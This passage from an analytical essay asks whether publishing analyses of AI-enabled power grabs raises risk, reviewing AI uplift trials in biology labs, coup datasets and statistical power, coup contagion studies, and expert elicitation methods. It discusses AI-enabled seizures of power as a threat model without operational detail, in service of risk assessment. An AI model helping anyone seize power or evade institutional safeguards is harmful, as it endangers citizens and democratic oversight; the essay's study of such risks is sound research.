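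Internal validity is about whether the AI caused the difference. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to track what people actually use, because someone in the control group can easily open a chatbot. Hong's team logged activity on the participants' devices and asked about AI use afterwards. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The guidelines also favour using one version of the AI system throughout the study. Hong's team instead gave participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 in around the sixth week. That makes it harder to say which models the result describes, but keeping the original models would have made the trial out of date sooner. People who have run such trials raised the same difficulty in interviews that RAND researchers published in 2026.

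External validity is whether a study's result holds for other people and settings. Kelly and colleagues ask authors to say where their findings should not be applied. Hong and colleagues do this, warning readers not to treat their estimate as a worst case for the most advanced AI. Students who come to a laboratory for four hours a day may differ from a determined attacker in ways that nobody has measured.

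The guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for a new claim about the effects of AI. This cuts the rate of false alarms from 5% to 0.5%. None of the p-values from Hong's main tests is close to that threshold. A stricter threshold also requires a larger trial. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 3,750 people in each group instead of 2,200.

Kelly and colleagues also want researchers to register their plans in advance, share their data and code, and disclose any support from companies whose products they test. Hong's team registered its plans and published its code. It reported that it had lowered the standard for success in the virus task after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew which group was which. Anthropic's trials are harder for outsiders to check because the company tests its own models and sets its own thresholds, although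 it uses outside graders.

Following all 33 guidelines would be expensive, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether doing so improves research. The guidelines are still a reasonable standard, and a trial that ignored most of them would be hard to justify.

### What makes these trials possible

Hong's trial had serious limits, but it was possible to run at all only because the subject has several convenient features:

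- Biologists know the steps in advance. Hong's team could divide the work into tasks and say exactly what counted as completing each one.
- Safe materials can replace dangerous ones. A novice who learns to produce a harmless virus uses many of the skills that a harmful one would require.
- The people of concern are easy to recruit. They are novices, and a city with several universities has thousands of them.
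- Staff can score the outcome within weeks, using instruments that count cells or read DNA.
- Researchers can keep the tool from a control group for as long as the trial lasts, by blocking it on the devices that participants use.

Recruiting participants is already becoming harder because developers are focusing more on experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgment of a newer model's chemical and biological risks, notes that the company already treats several of its models as a significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic now concentrates on whether its models could replace expert researchers or speed up their work. The reviewers urge it to run more evaluations with human participants, but expert virologists are much scarcer than undergraduates.

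Even with these advantages, no trial measures the harm itself. Researchers see whether someone can grow cells or write a plan, and have to infer from this how much more likely a biological attack has become. A 1.4-fold improvement in laboratory work would make attacks 1.4 times as frequent only if the number of people trying and their chances of getting past every other obstacle stayed the same. Those obstacles include obtaining the materials, avoiding detection and releasing the result, none of which Hong's trial tested.

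The trials also do not measure *a*, the chance of an attempt. Hong's team told participants what to make and paid them to come to the laboratory, so the trial could not show whether a chatbot would give anyone the idea of making a weapon or make the work look easy enough to try.

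## Why can no such trial be run on a governance analysis?

A trial of a governance analysis would need leaders willing to take part, a second group of leaders without access to the text, and a way to tell which group had become better at seizing power. Hong's team was able to use undergraduates, blocked websites and cell cultures in its trial, and still could not rule out that language models made no difference.

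People who run the easier kind of trial find even that difficult. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) approached 53 such people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. They discussed 16 studies, all but one of which were randomised trials comparing people who used a language model with people who did not. The studies had a median of 110 participants and ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Six were about biology, and seven looked at least partly at how much AI could help an attacker. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about the trials that developers run on their own models.

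All of these studies tested AI systems rather than texts. Most of the problems the interviewees described would also arise in a trial of a governance analysis, and would usually be worse.

### Leaders would not enrol

Paskov and colleagues found that researchers studying attackers often cannot recruit the people they care about, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. The same problem arises in studies of people who aren't dangerous. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

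Students are tolerable substitutes in biosecurity trials, because the attacker people worry about is often a novice too. But the readers who matter for a power grab are perhaps a few dozen people who run AI projects, governments or armed forces. Students have none of their resources, so testing them would show almost no uplift even if the text were dangerous.

Leaders have no reason to volunteer. A head of government who agreed to test whether a report made them better at overthrowing the constitution would face questions about why they had agreed. Anyone considering overthrowing it would refuse, or would enrol and hide their intentions, so the leaders who took part honestly would be the least useful to study.

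Obtaining consent could also spoil the comparison, because researchers normally have to tell participants what a study is about. This does little harm when a trial involves chatbots and cell cultures, but a general who is told that a trial concerns AI and the seizure of power learns the basic idea before the trial begins. If much of the uplift comes from that idea, as Bostrom's account of idea hazards suggests it could, the control group will already have received it.

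An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve such a trial. Hong's participants could practise on a harmless virus, but there is no harmless version of seizing a country. To test whether a text improves people's chances of success, researchers would have to let some participants' chances improve. Most of the risk would fall on citizens who had never agreed to take part.

### No task stands in for a seizure of power

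Researchers have to narrow a threat down before they can test it. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes the study didn't test. Another, working on a cybersecurity study, worried that its simulated networks might not be realistic enough for the results to mean anything.

Hong's team could at least list the steps for building a virus and check each one. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI-enabled power grab. Researchers could ask volunteers to write plans and have experts grade them, as Anthropic did for biological weapons. But Anthropic's graders had a detailed list of the steps involved, while political experts would have to grade on opinion. The exercise would also produce a set of plans for seizing power, ranked by quality.

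Unlike the growth of a novice's cells, a plot's success also depends on what other people have read. Some of the soldiers and officials it relies on may have read the same report and become harder to fool, so a plan that would have worked before publication could fail afterwards, even if the plotter's own knowledge hasn't changed.

Randomised trials assume that giving something to one participant does not change the results for another. Trials of AI systems break this assumption in small ways, for example when classmates swap tips. A trial on power grabs could break it more seriously, because the participants could be direct rivals. If one of two generals in the same country seized power, the other could not, regardless of what either had read.

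### Keeping the text from a control group

Researchers disagree about what the control group should have in trials of AI systems. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed allowed only basic internet searches, while others provided human experts or other software. In a trial of a governance analysis, it is fairly clear that the control group should have everything else that has been published.

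Keeping the new text from the control group is harder. One interviewee expected more cheating in these studies than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't obtain the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, lists some ways this happens: search engines now have AI built in, participants can use a commercial chatbot at home, and people who know each other may talk about the task.

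Research teams can restrict laptops, bring the two groups in at different times and offer an amnesty at the end to anyone who admits breaking the rules. These measures might work for eight weeks in a laboratory, but not on a head of state, who reads newspapers and has staff to read other material. The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups" was available as a podcast interview on the day the report came out. A leader could hear it from an adviser without knowing that the report existed, so an amnesty would not reveal the exposure.

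Researchers could avoid this by running the trial before publication, when they can still choose who reads the text. But at that stage most defenders haven't read it either, so the trial could at best measure gross uplift, while the decision to publish depends on the net effect.

Running the trial after defenders have responded does not help, because new safeguards hinder both groups. Suppose that defenders in the twenty-actor example have read the analysis and cut everyone's chance of success by a quarter. Leaders who have read it have a 0.55% chance of trying in a given year and a 16.5% chance of succeeding if they try. Leaders who have not read it have a 0.5% chance of trying and a 15% chance of succeeding. A trial comparing the two groups would find 21% more expected power grabs per leader among the readers. Yet if all twenty had read it, the expected total would still be 9% lower than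 if nobody had published it. The trial would therefore make a beneficial publication look harmful, and recruiting more leaders would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Measuring the publication's overall effect would require a comparison with a world in which nobody published the analysis.

Blinding is also a problem. In drug trials, patients usually don't know whether they have taken the drug or a placebo. People who use a chatbot know that they are using one, and Paskov and colleagues note that their expectations of it may affect how they perform. Blinding is easier with a text, because the control group can read a different article and neither group needs to know which one the researchers are interested in. That would work with ordinary readers, but a leader given an essay on how leaders seize power would probably guess that it was the one being studied, and would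 have every reason to behave well while the researchers were watching.

### The harm may come years later

AI systems can change during a study. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen nominally the same model start refusing more requests, apparently after an update. A published report stays the same, but its usefulness changes with the technology it describes. A leader who learned something from the Forethought report in 2025 might be unable to act on it until the AI systems the report describes exist, and a trial that ended before then would record no effect.

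Another interviewee said that a trial measures how well people can use a model now, but the people deciding whether to release it often want to know how well others will use it in a few years, once they have had practice. For a governance analysis, that delay could be a decade. By then many of the leaders in the trial would have left office, and the trial would not have tested their successors.

Suppose that researchers could somehow overcome all of this and simply counted successful power grabs. In the twenty-actor example, each leader has a 0.1% chance of seizing power in a given year without the publication and a 0.121% chance with it, before defenders respond. The formula that gave 2,200 novices per group for a laboratory trial gives about 390,000 leaders per group here. Following them for ten years instead of one would bring the number down to about 39,000, still rather more than the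 twenty available. (Ordinary coups are more frequent, but they are rare too.)

### Publications that researchers have put on trial

Some publications can still be tested by experiment. Researchers have run randomised trials on several kinds of text, and some randomised the texts instead of the readers.

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, commissioned experts to write Wikipedia articles on scientific subjects that it did not yet cover. They posted a random half and held back the rest. Afterwards, the wording of journal papers resembled the posted articles more than the withheld ones. Thompson and Hanley estimated that Wikipedia influences about one in every 300 words in related journal articles. Counting citations would have missed nearly all of this influence, because only about 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia.

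Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, did the same with summaries of 154 Irish Supreme Court cases, posting 77 and withholding the rest. According to MIT News' *Study finds Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, a public article increased a case's citations by more than 20%. The effect appeared in the High Court, which has the heaviest caseload, but not in the two courts above it.

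This design works well even when a text spreads beyond its direct readers. A judge might have read the summary on Wikipedia, seen part of it beside a list of search results or heard about the case from a lawyer who had read it. All of these count as effects of the article, because the trial compares cases, not judges. The team chose Ireland partly because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases, which left plenty of important ones to write about. They also picked areas of law where judges often cite earlier decisions, so that any difference would show up sooner.

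News articles reach too many people at once for researchers to find an unexposed group. King (2019) gave this in a lecture as one reason why randomising the news is usually impossible. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, solved the problem by randomising dates. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote about 13,000 additional posts in the broad policy areas concerned, equal to about 63% of a normal day's discussion. Periods without the articles could serve as the control because the effect appeared within days.

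To apply the Irish design to power grabs, researchers would write analyses of a hundred different institutional weaknesses, publish fifty at random and count how often someone exploited each weakness. The field has only a few dozen people, so writing the analyses would take a long time. The bigger obstacle is that in most years there would be no AI-enabled power grabs to count in either group, whereas Irish judges cite precedents all the time. Randomizing the publication dates wouldn't help either, since someone may act on an analysis years after reading it.

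### Mayors and tax letters

Political leaders have taken part in such trials too. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran one with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in late 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, which earlier trials had found to increase payment. They did not invite the other 937. Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and asked whether they were sending reminders.

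Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest. Because this would have made a direct comparison with the mayors who stayed away misleading, the team used the random invitations to estimate the effect of attending. The estimate was 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7% in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to just under 21. An invitation alone raised the rate by only about 4 points, since most invited mayors did not attend.

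The effect is probably real, but the trial only just detected it, even with more than 1,800 mayors and the help of a trusted national association. The team had also chosen the policy carefully. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue, the letters were cheap and easy to send, and nobody was likely to object. Hjort and colleagues warn that research may have less effect on policy when a measure is expensive, difficult or politically sensitive.

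The trial relied on conditions that are almost all missing for power grabs. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, and each mayor can decide to send letters regardless of what other mayors do. Mayors who send them have no reason to hide it, and a tax official can confirm it by telephone. The letters start going out within a year or two. If the research had been wrong, the municipalities would at worst have wasted some money on postage.

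Information also leaked to tax officials in the treated municipalities, who ended up with more accurate beliefs about the letters although only the mayors had been invited to the session. This did not harm the trial, because the team was comparing whole municipalities. In a trial on power grabs, a leader might tell an adviser what they had read, and the adviser might mention it to another government. That could contaminate the control group and spread dangerous information.

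Hjort and colleagues also could not tell how much the mayors in the Brazilian trial were responding to the evidence and how much to the idea of sending letters. An author deciding how much detail to cut from a governance analysis needs to know this, because if leaders respond mainly to the idea, removing the detail will do little to reduce the uplift.

### The parts that could be tested

For a publication to affect the risk of a power grab, someone has to come across its argument, understand it, remember it, believe that it could work and then act on it. Researchers could safely test several of these steps on ordinary readers, provided they did not assume that generals would respond the same way.

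Comprehension is the easiest to test. Before publication, researchers could give half of a group of volunteers a general warning and the other half a more detailed draft, then ask both which safeguards a country needs and why. Assuming that 50% of those who read the general version could explain the main weakness, and 65% of those who read the detailed one could, about 170 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A second test a month later would measure recall. If the extra detail did not improve readers' understanding of the safeguards, the author could cut it with little loss to defenders.

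*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis tests and describe in detail how people use the tool. A comprehension test need not give them up, because it can easily recruit enough people. The advice makes more sense when suitable readers are scarce. Half a dozen retired ministers or officers could mark what was new to them in a draft, and their comments would be useful even though there would be far too few of them for a statistical test.

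Researchers could also test whether a text makes a power grab seem more feasible by showing readers different versions and comparing their answers on how likely a leader would be to succeed. This bears on *a*, the chance of an attempt. The same survey could ask whether readers think other leaders are already planning to seize power, the belief that could start a scramble. Hjort and colleagues measured beliefs in a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, who read the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On first seeing a study, the officials moved their estimates an average of a little over a third of the way towards its result. About 28% appeared not to change their estimates, though some may have made changes too small for the survey to record.

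People can change their beliefs without deciding to act, and a president's beliefs may not change in the same way as volunteers'. But if a detailed draft made a power grab look much easier to ordinary readers than a general one did, the author would have a reason to revise it. Finding no such difference would be weaker evidence, because a detail that seems obvious or unconvincing to a volunteer might be the information a well-placed official lacked.

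Researchers have done the most work on defenders' uptake. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, sent emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and randomly varied the content. Compared with an email that only described the organisation behind it, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which is a much smaller step than passing a law. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, studied something closer to actual decisions by randomly giving state legislators research on proposals before them.

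A group that wanted to promote safeguards against power grabs could do something similar. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that researchers make more use of products that companies release in stages, and briefings could be staged too. If the group planned to brief every state legislature, it could draw the order at random, then check whether those it had briefed early were adopting more safeguards than those still waiting. Every legislature would eventually be briefed, and a state legislator is a much less worrying reader than a head of state.

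Such a trial is difficult to run on national governments and leading AI companies, where most of the safeguards belong, because there are so few of them. Suppose a briefing raised the share of governments adopting some rule from 5% to 15%. Detecting that increase would take about 140 governments in each group, but there are only about 200 in the world, and far fewer leading AI companies. Even a successful trial would show only that defenders had adopted the safeguard, not that it reduced the chance of a successful power grab by enough to break even.

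No trial can measure the remaining steps, which are whether a leader who has read an analysis is more likely to attempt a power grab, whether the attempt is more likely to succeed, and whether a safeguard would hold if someone tried. Trials can measure more of the steps by which a publication helps defenders than of those by which it helps attackers, so they will tend to produce better evidence of its benefits than of its harms. An author who relied on trials alone would therefore publish too readily.

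## Could the record of real coups reveal the effect of a publication?

Political scientists have counted coups for decades, so we could compare how often people attempted them before and after a publication came out. If the publication made power grabs more likely, attempts should become more frequent. This comparison would cover the steps that no trial can test, because leaders won't join an experiment, while everyone in the record actually tried to seize power. But the record is short, and most of the coups in it happened in countries quite unlike the ones that build advanced AI.

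### What the datasets contain

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, introduced the dataset that much of this research uses, and they still update it. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to remove the sitting executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

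The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) reports more than 490 failed and successful coup attempts since 1950. The study *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 successes in the same dataset between 1950 and 2024, so about half of all attempts succeeded.

That is more than six attempts a year on average, but recent years have had fewer. The NewsHawks' *There have been about 475 global coup attempts since 1950* reports 28 attempts from 2008 through 2017, the fewest in any ten-year period since at least 1960. Africa then had a new wave, with 11 successful and five failed coups between 2020 and early December 2025, or about 2.7 a year, according to Salah Ben Hammou and Powell in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. Allowing for a few elsewhere, three a year is a reasonable working figure for the world. The latest attempt was in Niger, where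 young soldiers rose against the military government in August, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026).

Subtracting an old total from a new one gives a misleading rate. In *Map*, a Washington Post article, Taylor (2016) put the total at about 475 attempts by July 2016. Subtracting that from the newer total leaves little more than fifteen for the following decade, about as many as Africa alone had between 2020 and 2025. The editors presumably revise old entries as well as add new ones, and in August 2026 Powell and Thyne announced that further "substantial revisions" were coming.

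The count depends heavily on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realised coups and 408 attempts between 1945 and early 2026, nearly twice as many as Powell and Thyne. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt.

Neither total measures how often people attempt coups in rich democracies. The closest figure is for Europe, which had 17 attempts between 1950 and October 2023, eight of them successful, according to VOA's *By The Numbers*. Africa had 220 in the same period. The European figure is still too high for this purpose because it includes attempts in dictatorships, such as Portugal in 1974, when junior officers overthrew the government.

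### Has there been an AI-enabled power grab?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have documented one.

Some writers have described events that come close to an AI-enabled power grab. In *IT IS A COUP*, Carole Cadwalladr calls the entry of Elon Musk's team into the US Treasury's computer systems a coup. She describes access to government data and code, which does not in itself depend on advanced AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay on AI in autocracies, discusses rulers who use automated systems to watch their own officials. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments started withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Such a tool helps a ruler keep power, and a slow power grab could grow out of it, but the essay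 doesn't report one.

An empty record is weak evidence that the risk is low. The AI systems that Forethought worries about did not exist for nearly all of the period since 1950. Even if suitable systems had been available for the past two years, zero attempts would be compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 attempts a year. At that rate, two years would pass without an attempt about 5% of the time.

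### How many years of data would it take?

At three attempts a year, ten years would bring about thirty. Chance alone would often move that figure up or down by five or six, while a 10% rise would add only three. To separate the two, researchers need

years on each side = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the average numbers of attempts a year before and after publication. The first bracket is the same as in the formula for laboratory trials. Suppose there are five attempts a year, and a publication raises that to 5.5. The calculation is then 7.84 × 10.5 / 0.25, or about 330 years before publication and another 330 after it.

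| Attempts a year before publication | Years needed on each side to detect a 10% rise | Years needed on each side to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (assumed) | about 330 | about 5 |
| 3 (roughly the recent world rate) | about 550 | about 8 |
| 0.23 (Europe since 1950) | about 7,100 | about 100 |
| 0.05 (assumed for established democracies) | about 33,000 | about 470 |

However often coups are attempted, detecting a 10% rise takes about 3,500 attempts in total, before and after publication. That is seven times as many as Powell and Thyne have recorded since 1950. Knowing the earlier rate exactly would only halve the wait after publication. With ten years of data on each side of publication and three attempts a year beforehand, attempts would have to rise by nearly 90% before researchers could reliably detect the change.

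These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, one coup in a country makes another there more likely, so attempts cluster and the yearly counts vary more than the formula assumes. If the variance of those counts is twice what the formula assumes, the study needs twice as many years.

A publication could also raise the chance that an attempt succeeds. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 attempts in each period. At three attempts a year, each period would have to last about 520 years.

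The calculation so far supposes that the publication affects coups of every kind. An analysis of AI-enabled power grabs would mainly affect coups that depend on AI, which might be a small share of the total. In the twenty-actor example, the publication raises the number of AI-enabled attempts from 0.1 to 0.11 a year. If researchers counted only those attempts, they would need about 16,000 years of data on each side. If they also counted three ordinary attempts a year, they would need nearly half a million years on each side.

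The record could eventually reveal the effect of a disastrous publication, because a doubling of coups worldwide might show up within a decade. It would not reveal effects as small as those that authors are arguing about.

### Problems that more data would not solve

Even an unlimited record of coups would not show what caused a change in their frequency. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) notes that Africa had as many coup attempts in 2021 as in the previous six years combined. It discusses possible reasons, including jihadist violence, disputed elections and the African Union's increasingly uneven response to coups since 2017. If someone had published a handbook for coup plotters in 2020, a simple comparison of the years before and after would have made the handbook look very dangerous, even if it had no effect.

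Researchers write about AI-enabled power grabs because they expect AI to make them possible. If they are right, attempts will become more frequent after they publish, whether or not anyone reads their work. Someone who compared the number of attempts before and after publication would mistake this increase for an effect of the publication.

Researchers could instead look at individual plots and try to find out what the plotters had read. Plotters have reasons to hide this, and most of the surviving evidence comes from failed plots, after which police seize documents and question suspects. Plotters who succeed control the police and can tell the story as they like. Suppose ten groups read the same analysis and five of them take power. Investigators might find copies in the homes of the five groups that failed and never search the other five, so it would look as if only failed plotters had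 read the analysis.

Records of failed plots are unreliable too, since a government can invent a plot to justify arresting its opponents. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) mentions arrests in Jordan on possibly fabricated charges of coup plotting. News Ghana's *Burkina Faso Reports Foiled Coup Attempt Linked to Former Leader* (2026) describes an alleged plot on 3 January 2026 that local media reported in detail. Two days later, the government had issued no formal statement, and the BBC, Reuters and Al Jazeera had not covered it. Fact-checkers had already found a series of false coup stories about the country, including one that used a deepfake video of a military attaché. A 2023 study, summarised in Wikipedia's article *Coup d'état*, found that international news is good enough for recording attempted coups, but that recording plots and rumours requires local sources.

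Prevented power grabs are even harder to find. If a company reads an analysis and closes a route to power, the person who might have used it may never try, so there would be no arrest and no entry in any dataset. The benefit could appear only as a slightly lower number of attempts, which would take centuries to detect. But if a usurper were caught with a copy of the analysis, newspapers would report it immediately. Case histories of plots are therefore biased against publication, unlike trials, which are biased in its favour.

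Gradual takeovers don't fit into the record. A coup has a date, and the seven-day rule settles whether it succeeded, but a president who postpones an election, ignores a court and replaces the army's commander over five years gives researchers no single day to compare with a publication date. Powell and Thyne's definition also leaves out takeovers by sitting leaders, because nobody is trying to remove the executive, so an AI-enabled power grab by a sitting head of state would not appear in their dataset. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* treats takeovers by sitting leaders separately, as "autocoups".

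### Do coups inspire other coups?

Political scientists have spent half a century studying whether a coup in one country makes coups elsewhere more likely. That should be easier to answer than whether a publication makes coups more likely, because a successful coup has a known date and generals throughout the region hear about it. Researchers also have more than two hundred successful coups to study, while someone assessing a particular report has only one publication.

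Li and Thompson (1975), in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*, carried out the first systematic test with worldwide data of whether coups spread between countries. They used coups from 1946 to 1970. If coups were independent and equally likely in every year, the yearly counts would vary by chance according to a Poisson distribution. Li and Thompson compared this with a "contagious" version of the distribution, and used a third model to look for links between coups at different times. They concluded that earlier coups did affect the chance of later ones elsewhere.

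Later studies disagreed, sometimes about the direction of the effect. As Good Authority recounts, James Lutz and Tormod Lunde found that coups in African countries made coups next door more likely. Fabrice Lehoucq and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, using 106 years of data from Latin America, found that coups made coups next door less likely.

*Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) argued that much of the earlier evidence could not separate the influence of one coup on another from causes they shared. If coups were ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a coup in Latin America would be ten times as likely to have another close behind it in the same region, even if no plotter paid any attention to events abroad. A worldwide recession can also make coups look contagious, by weakening many governments at once. Li and Thompson had not adjusted for regional differences or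 for bad years.

Miller and colleagues estimated whether successful coups abroad predicted a coup attempt at home, always adjusting for the region and for changes over time. They ran the analysis with every combination of the less obvious choices, such as how many years to look back and which features of a country to include. They repeated it for seven kinds of connection between countries, including shared borders, alliances and trade. Of nearly 1.2 million estimates, 2.1% showed a statistically significant increase in attempts. If there were no effect, about 2.5% would be expected to show one by chance.

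The estimates all draw on the same few hundred coups, so they don't amount to a million separate pieces of evidence. They are still a good reason to doubt that coups abroad have a large effect on average, but they could easily have missed a rise of a few per cent.

Ben Hammou and Powell think that plotters do watch each other, but that statistical tests usually look for imitation too soon after the first coup. Their main example is the Free Officers, who overthrew Egypt's king in 1952. Officers in Iraq followed in 1958, in Yemen in 1962 and in Libya in 1969, after Gamal Abdel Nasser had become a hero across the region and a coup looked more rewarding. Many tests look back three years at most. The objection applies less to Miller and colleagues, who tried periods of up to ten years, though even ten years would not connect Libya's coup to Egypt's. Longer periods also make it harder to attribute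 the second coup to the first, because more other things could have caused it.

Leaders watch foreign coups too. Within a day of the coup in Gabon in August 2023, Cameroon's president reshuffled senior defence officials, and Rwanda's president retired twelve generals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests that coups may be contagious but seldom spread because governments act to contain them. If so, contagion and the precautions against it could cancel out, and a statistical test would show no effect. Miller and colleagues found that governments did tend to divide their forces among more organisations after coups in their region, which makes a plot harder to coordinate. But countries with divided forces had no fewer coup attempts, and leaving out countries that had recently changed the number of organisations did not affect the main result. Other precautions, such as arrests and pay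 rises for soldiers, might still have hidden some influence from foreign coups.

Miller and colleagues also explain why they would expect little influence. A coup depends on loyalties inside a particular army, and senior officers already know how to use force, so they have little to learn from a coup abroad. People who organise mass protests often have less experience and more to learn. Protests, strikes and transitions to democracy did spread between countries when tested with the same statistical method. On this account, a conventional manual on coups would give most generals very little uplift. An analysis of AI-enabled power grabs might give them more, because even a general who knows an army thoroughly may not know which of its soldiers an AI system could replace.

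## How far can expert judgement help?

Neither trials nor the record of past coups can settle whether a governance analysis makes power grabs more likely, so the remaining option is to ask experts. If an author asks them informally, their answers will depend on who speaks first and on how each person interprets the question. Expert elicitation tries to avoid these problems by using a structured procedure to obtain probabilities from specialists and combine them.

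### How an elicitation works

The organisers start by defining the event precisely enough that everyone would later agree on whether it had happened. This is hard to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. A question about power grabs would have many more borderline cases. The organisers would have to specify which countries count, how long the usurper must hold power, and who decides whether the seizure was illegitimate or depended on AI.

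Each expert then gives two probabilities, one supposing that the authors publish and one supposing they don't. Authors may be more likely to publish when they think the danger is close, so the first probability could reasonably be higher even if publishing had no effect. The organisers can prevent this by asking experts to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the authors publish. They also have to say whether experts should assume that defenders respond, since otherwise some will estimate gross uplift and others the net effect.

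Asking experts for the risk twice, first without publication and then with it, can also miss small changes. An expert who puts the risk at 2% will probably say 2% both times, even if they believe publication raises it by a tenth, because few people think in steps of 0.2 percentage points. Asking for the second answer as a percentage change from the first works better.

In the Delphi method, experts answer privately and write down their reasons. They then read each other's reasons, usually without names attached, and may revise their answers, repeating the process over several rounds. Organisers can also let people talk to each other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in online groups and could submit new ones. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*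 (2023), specialists were in separate groups from superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. In the study *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the experts first went through the questions together and rewrote several of them, then gave their estimates to the facilitator in confidence.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers, most simply by taking the median. Suppose five experts think that publication would change the risk by −20%, 0%, +5%, +10% and +200%. The median is +5% and the mean is +39%. Using the median limits the effect of the fifth expert's answer, which is useful if they have misunderstood the question but a drawback if they have noticed something the others missed.

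### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each seed question, an expert usually gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 5% chance of being above the high value. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the p-value from testing whether the expert's results fit this pattern.

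Suppose that the true answers to 20 questions fall into Ann's four ranges as 3, 7, 7 and 3, and into Ben's as 5, 5, 5 and 5. Both are overconfident, since too many true answers fall in the two outer ranges. Ann's score is about 0.10 and Ben's is about 0.0001, so Ann counts for more than 700 times as much as Ben.

The method also rewards narrow ranges, because very wide ones are little use. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an informativeness score. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which examines a World Health Organization study of food-borne disease, describes a twofold difference in informativeness as very noticeable, so Ben can't make up for his poor calibration by being more precise. The organisers may also exclude everyone below a cut-off, which they set wherever the combined forecast scores best.

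Cooke and Louis Goossens tested the method on 45 earlier studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that it beat equal weighting in 44 of them, and beat both equal weighting and the single best expert in 27. But Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the method's own measure, using the same seed questions that had set the weights, which gave the method an advantage.

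Eggstaff and colleagues later removed part of this advantage by using some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them, for every possible split in 62 studies. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, which defends using Cooke's method to forecast sea-level rise, presents the results as strong support for the method. But *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse. The weighting probably helps when the seed questions closely resemble the real one.

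A newer criticism is that the calibration score treats seed questions as independent, although organisers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One surprise can then make a good expert wrong on many questions at once. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts and found that a test meant to reject 5% of them rejected up to 68%. Calleo also re-examined three real studies, two of them about political violence, terrorism or conflict, and estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

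Someone who used Cooke's method for AI-enabled power grabs would probably run into this problem, since the obvious seed questions are about ordinary coups. If five of them were about coup attempts in Africa in different years since 2020, an expert who underestimated the recent wave could get all five wrong. A high score would also reveal little about whether an expert understood what an AI system could do for a plotter, because it would show only that they knew about coups.

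### The closest precedent

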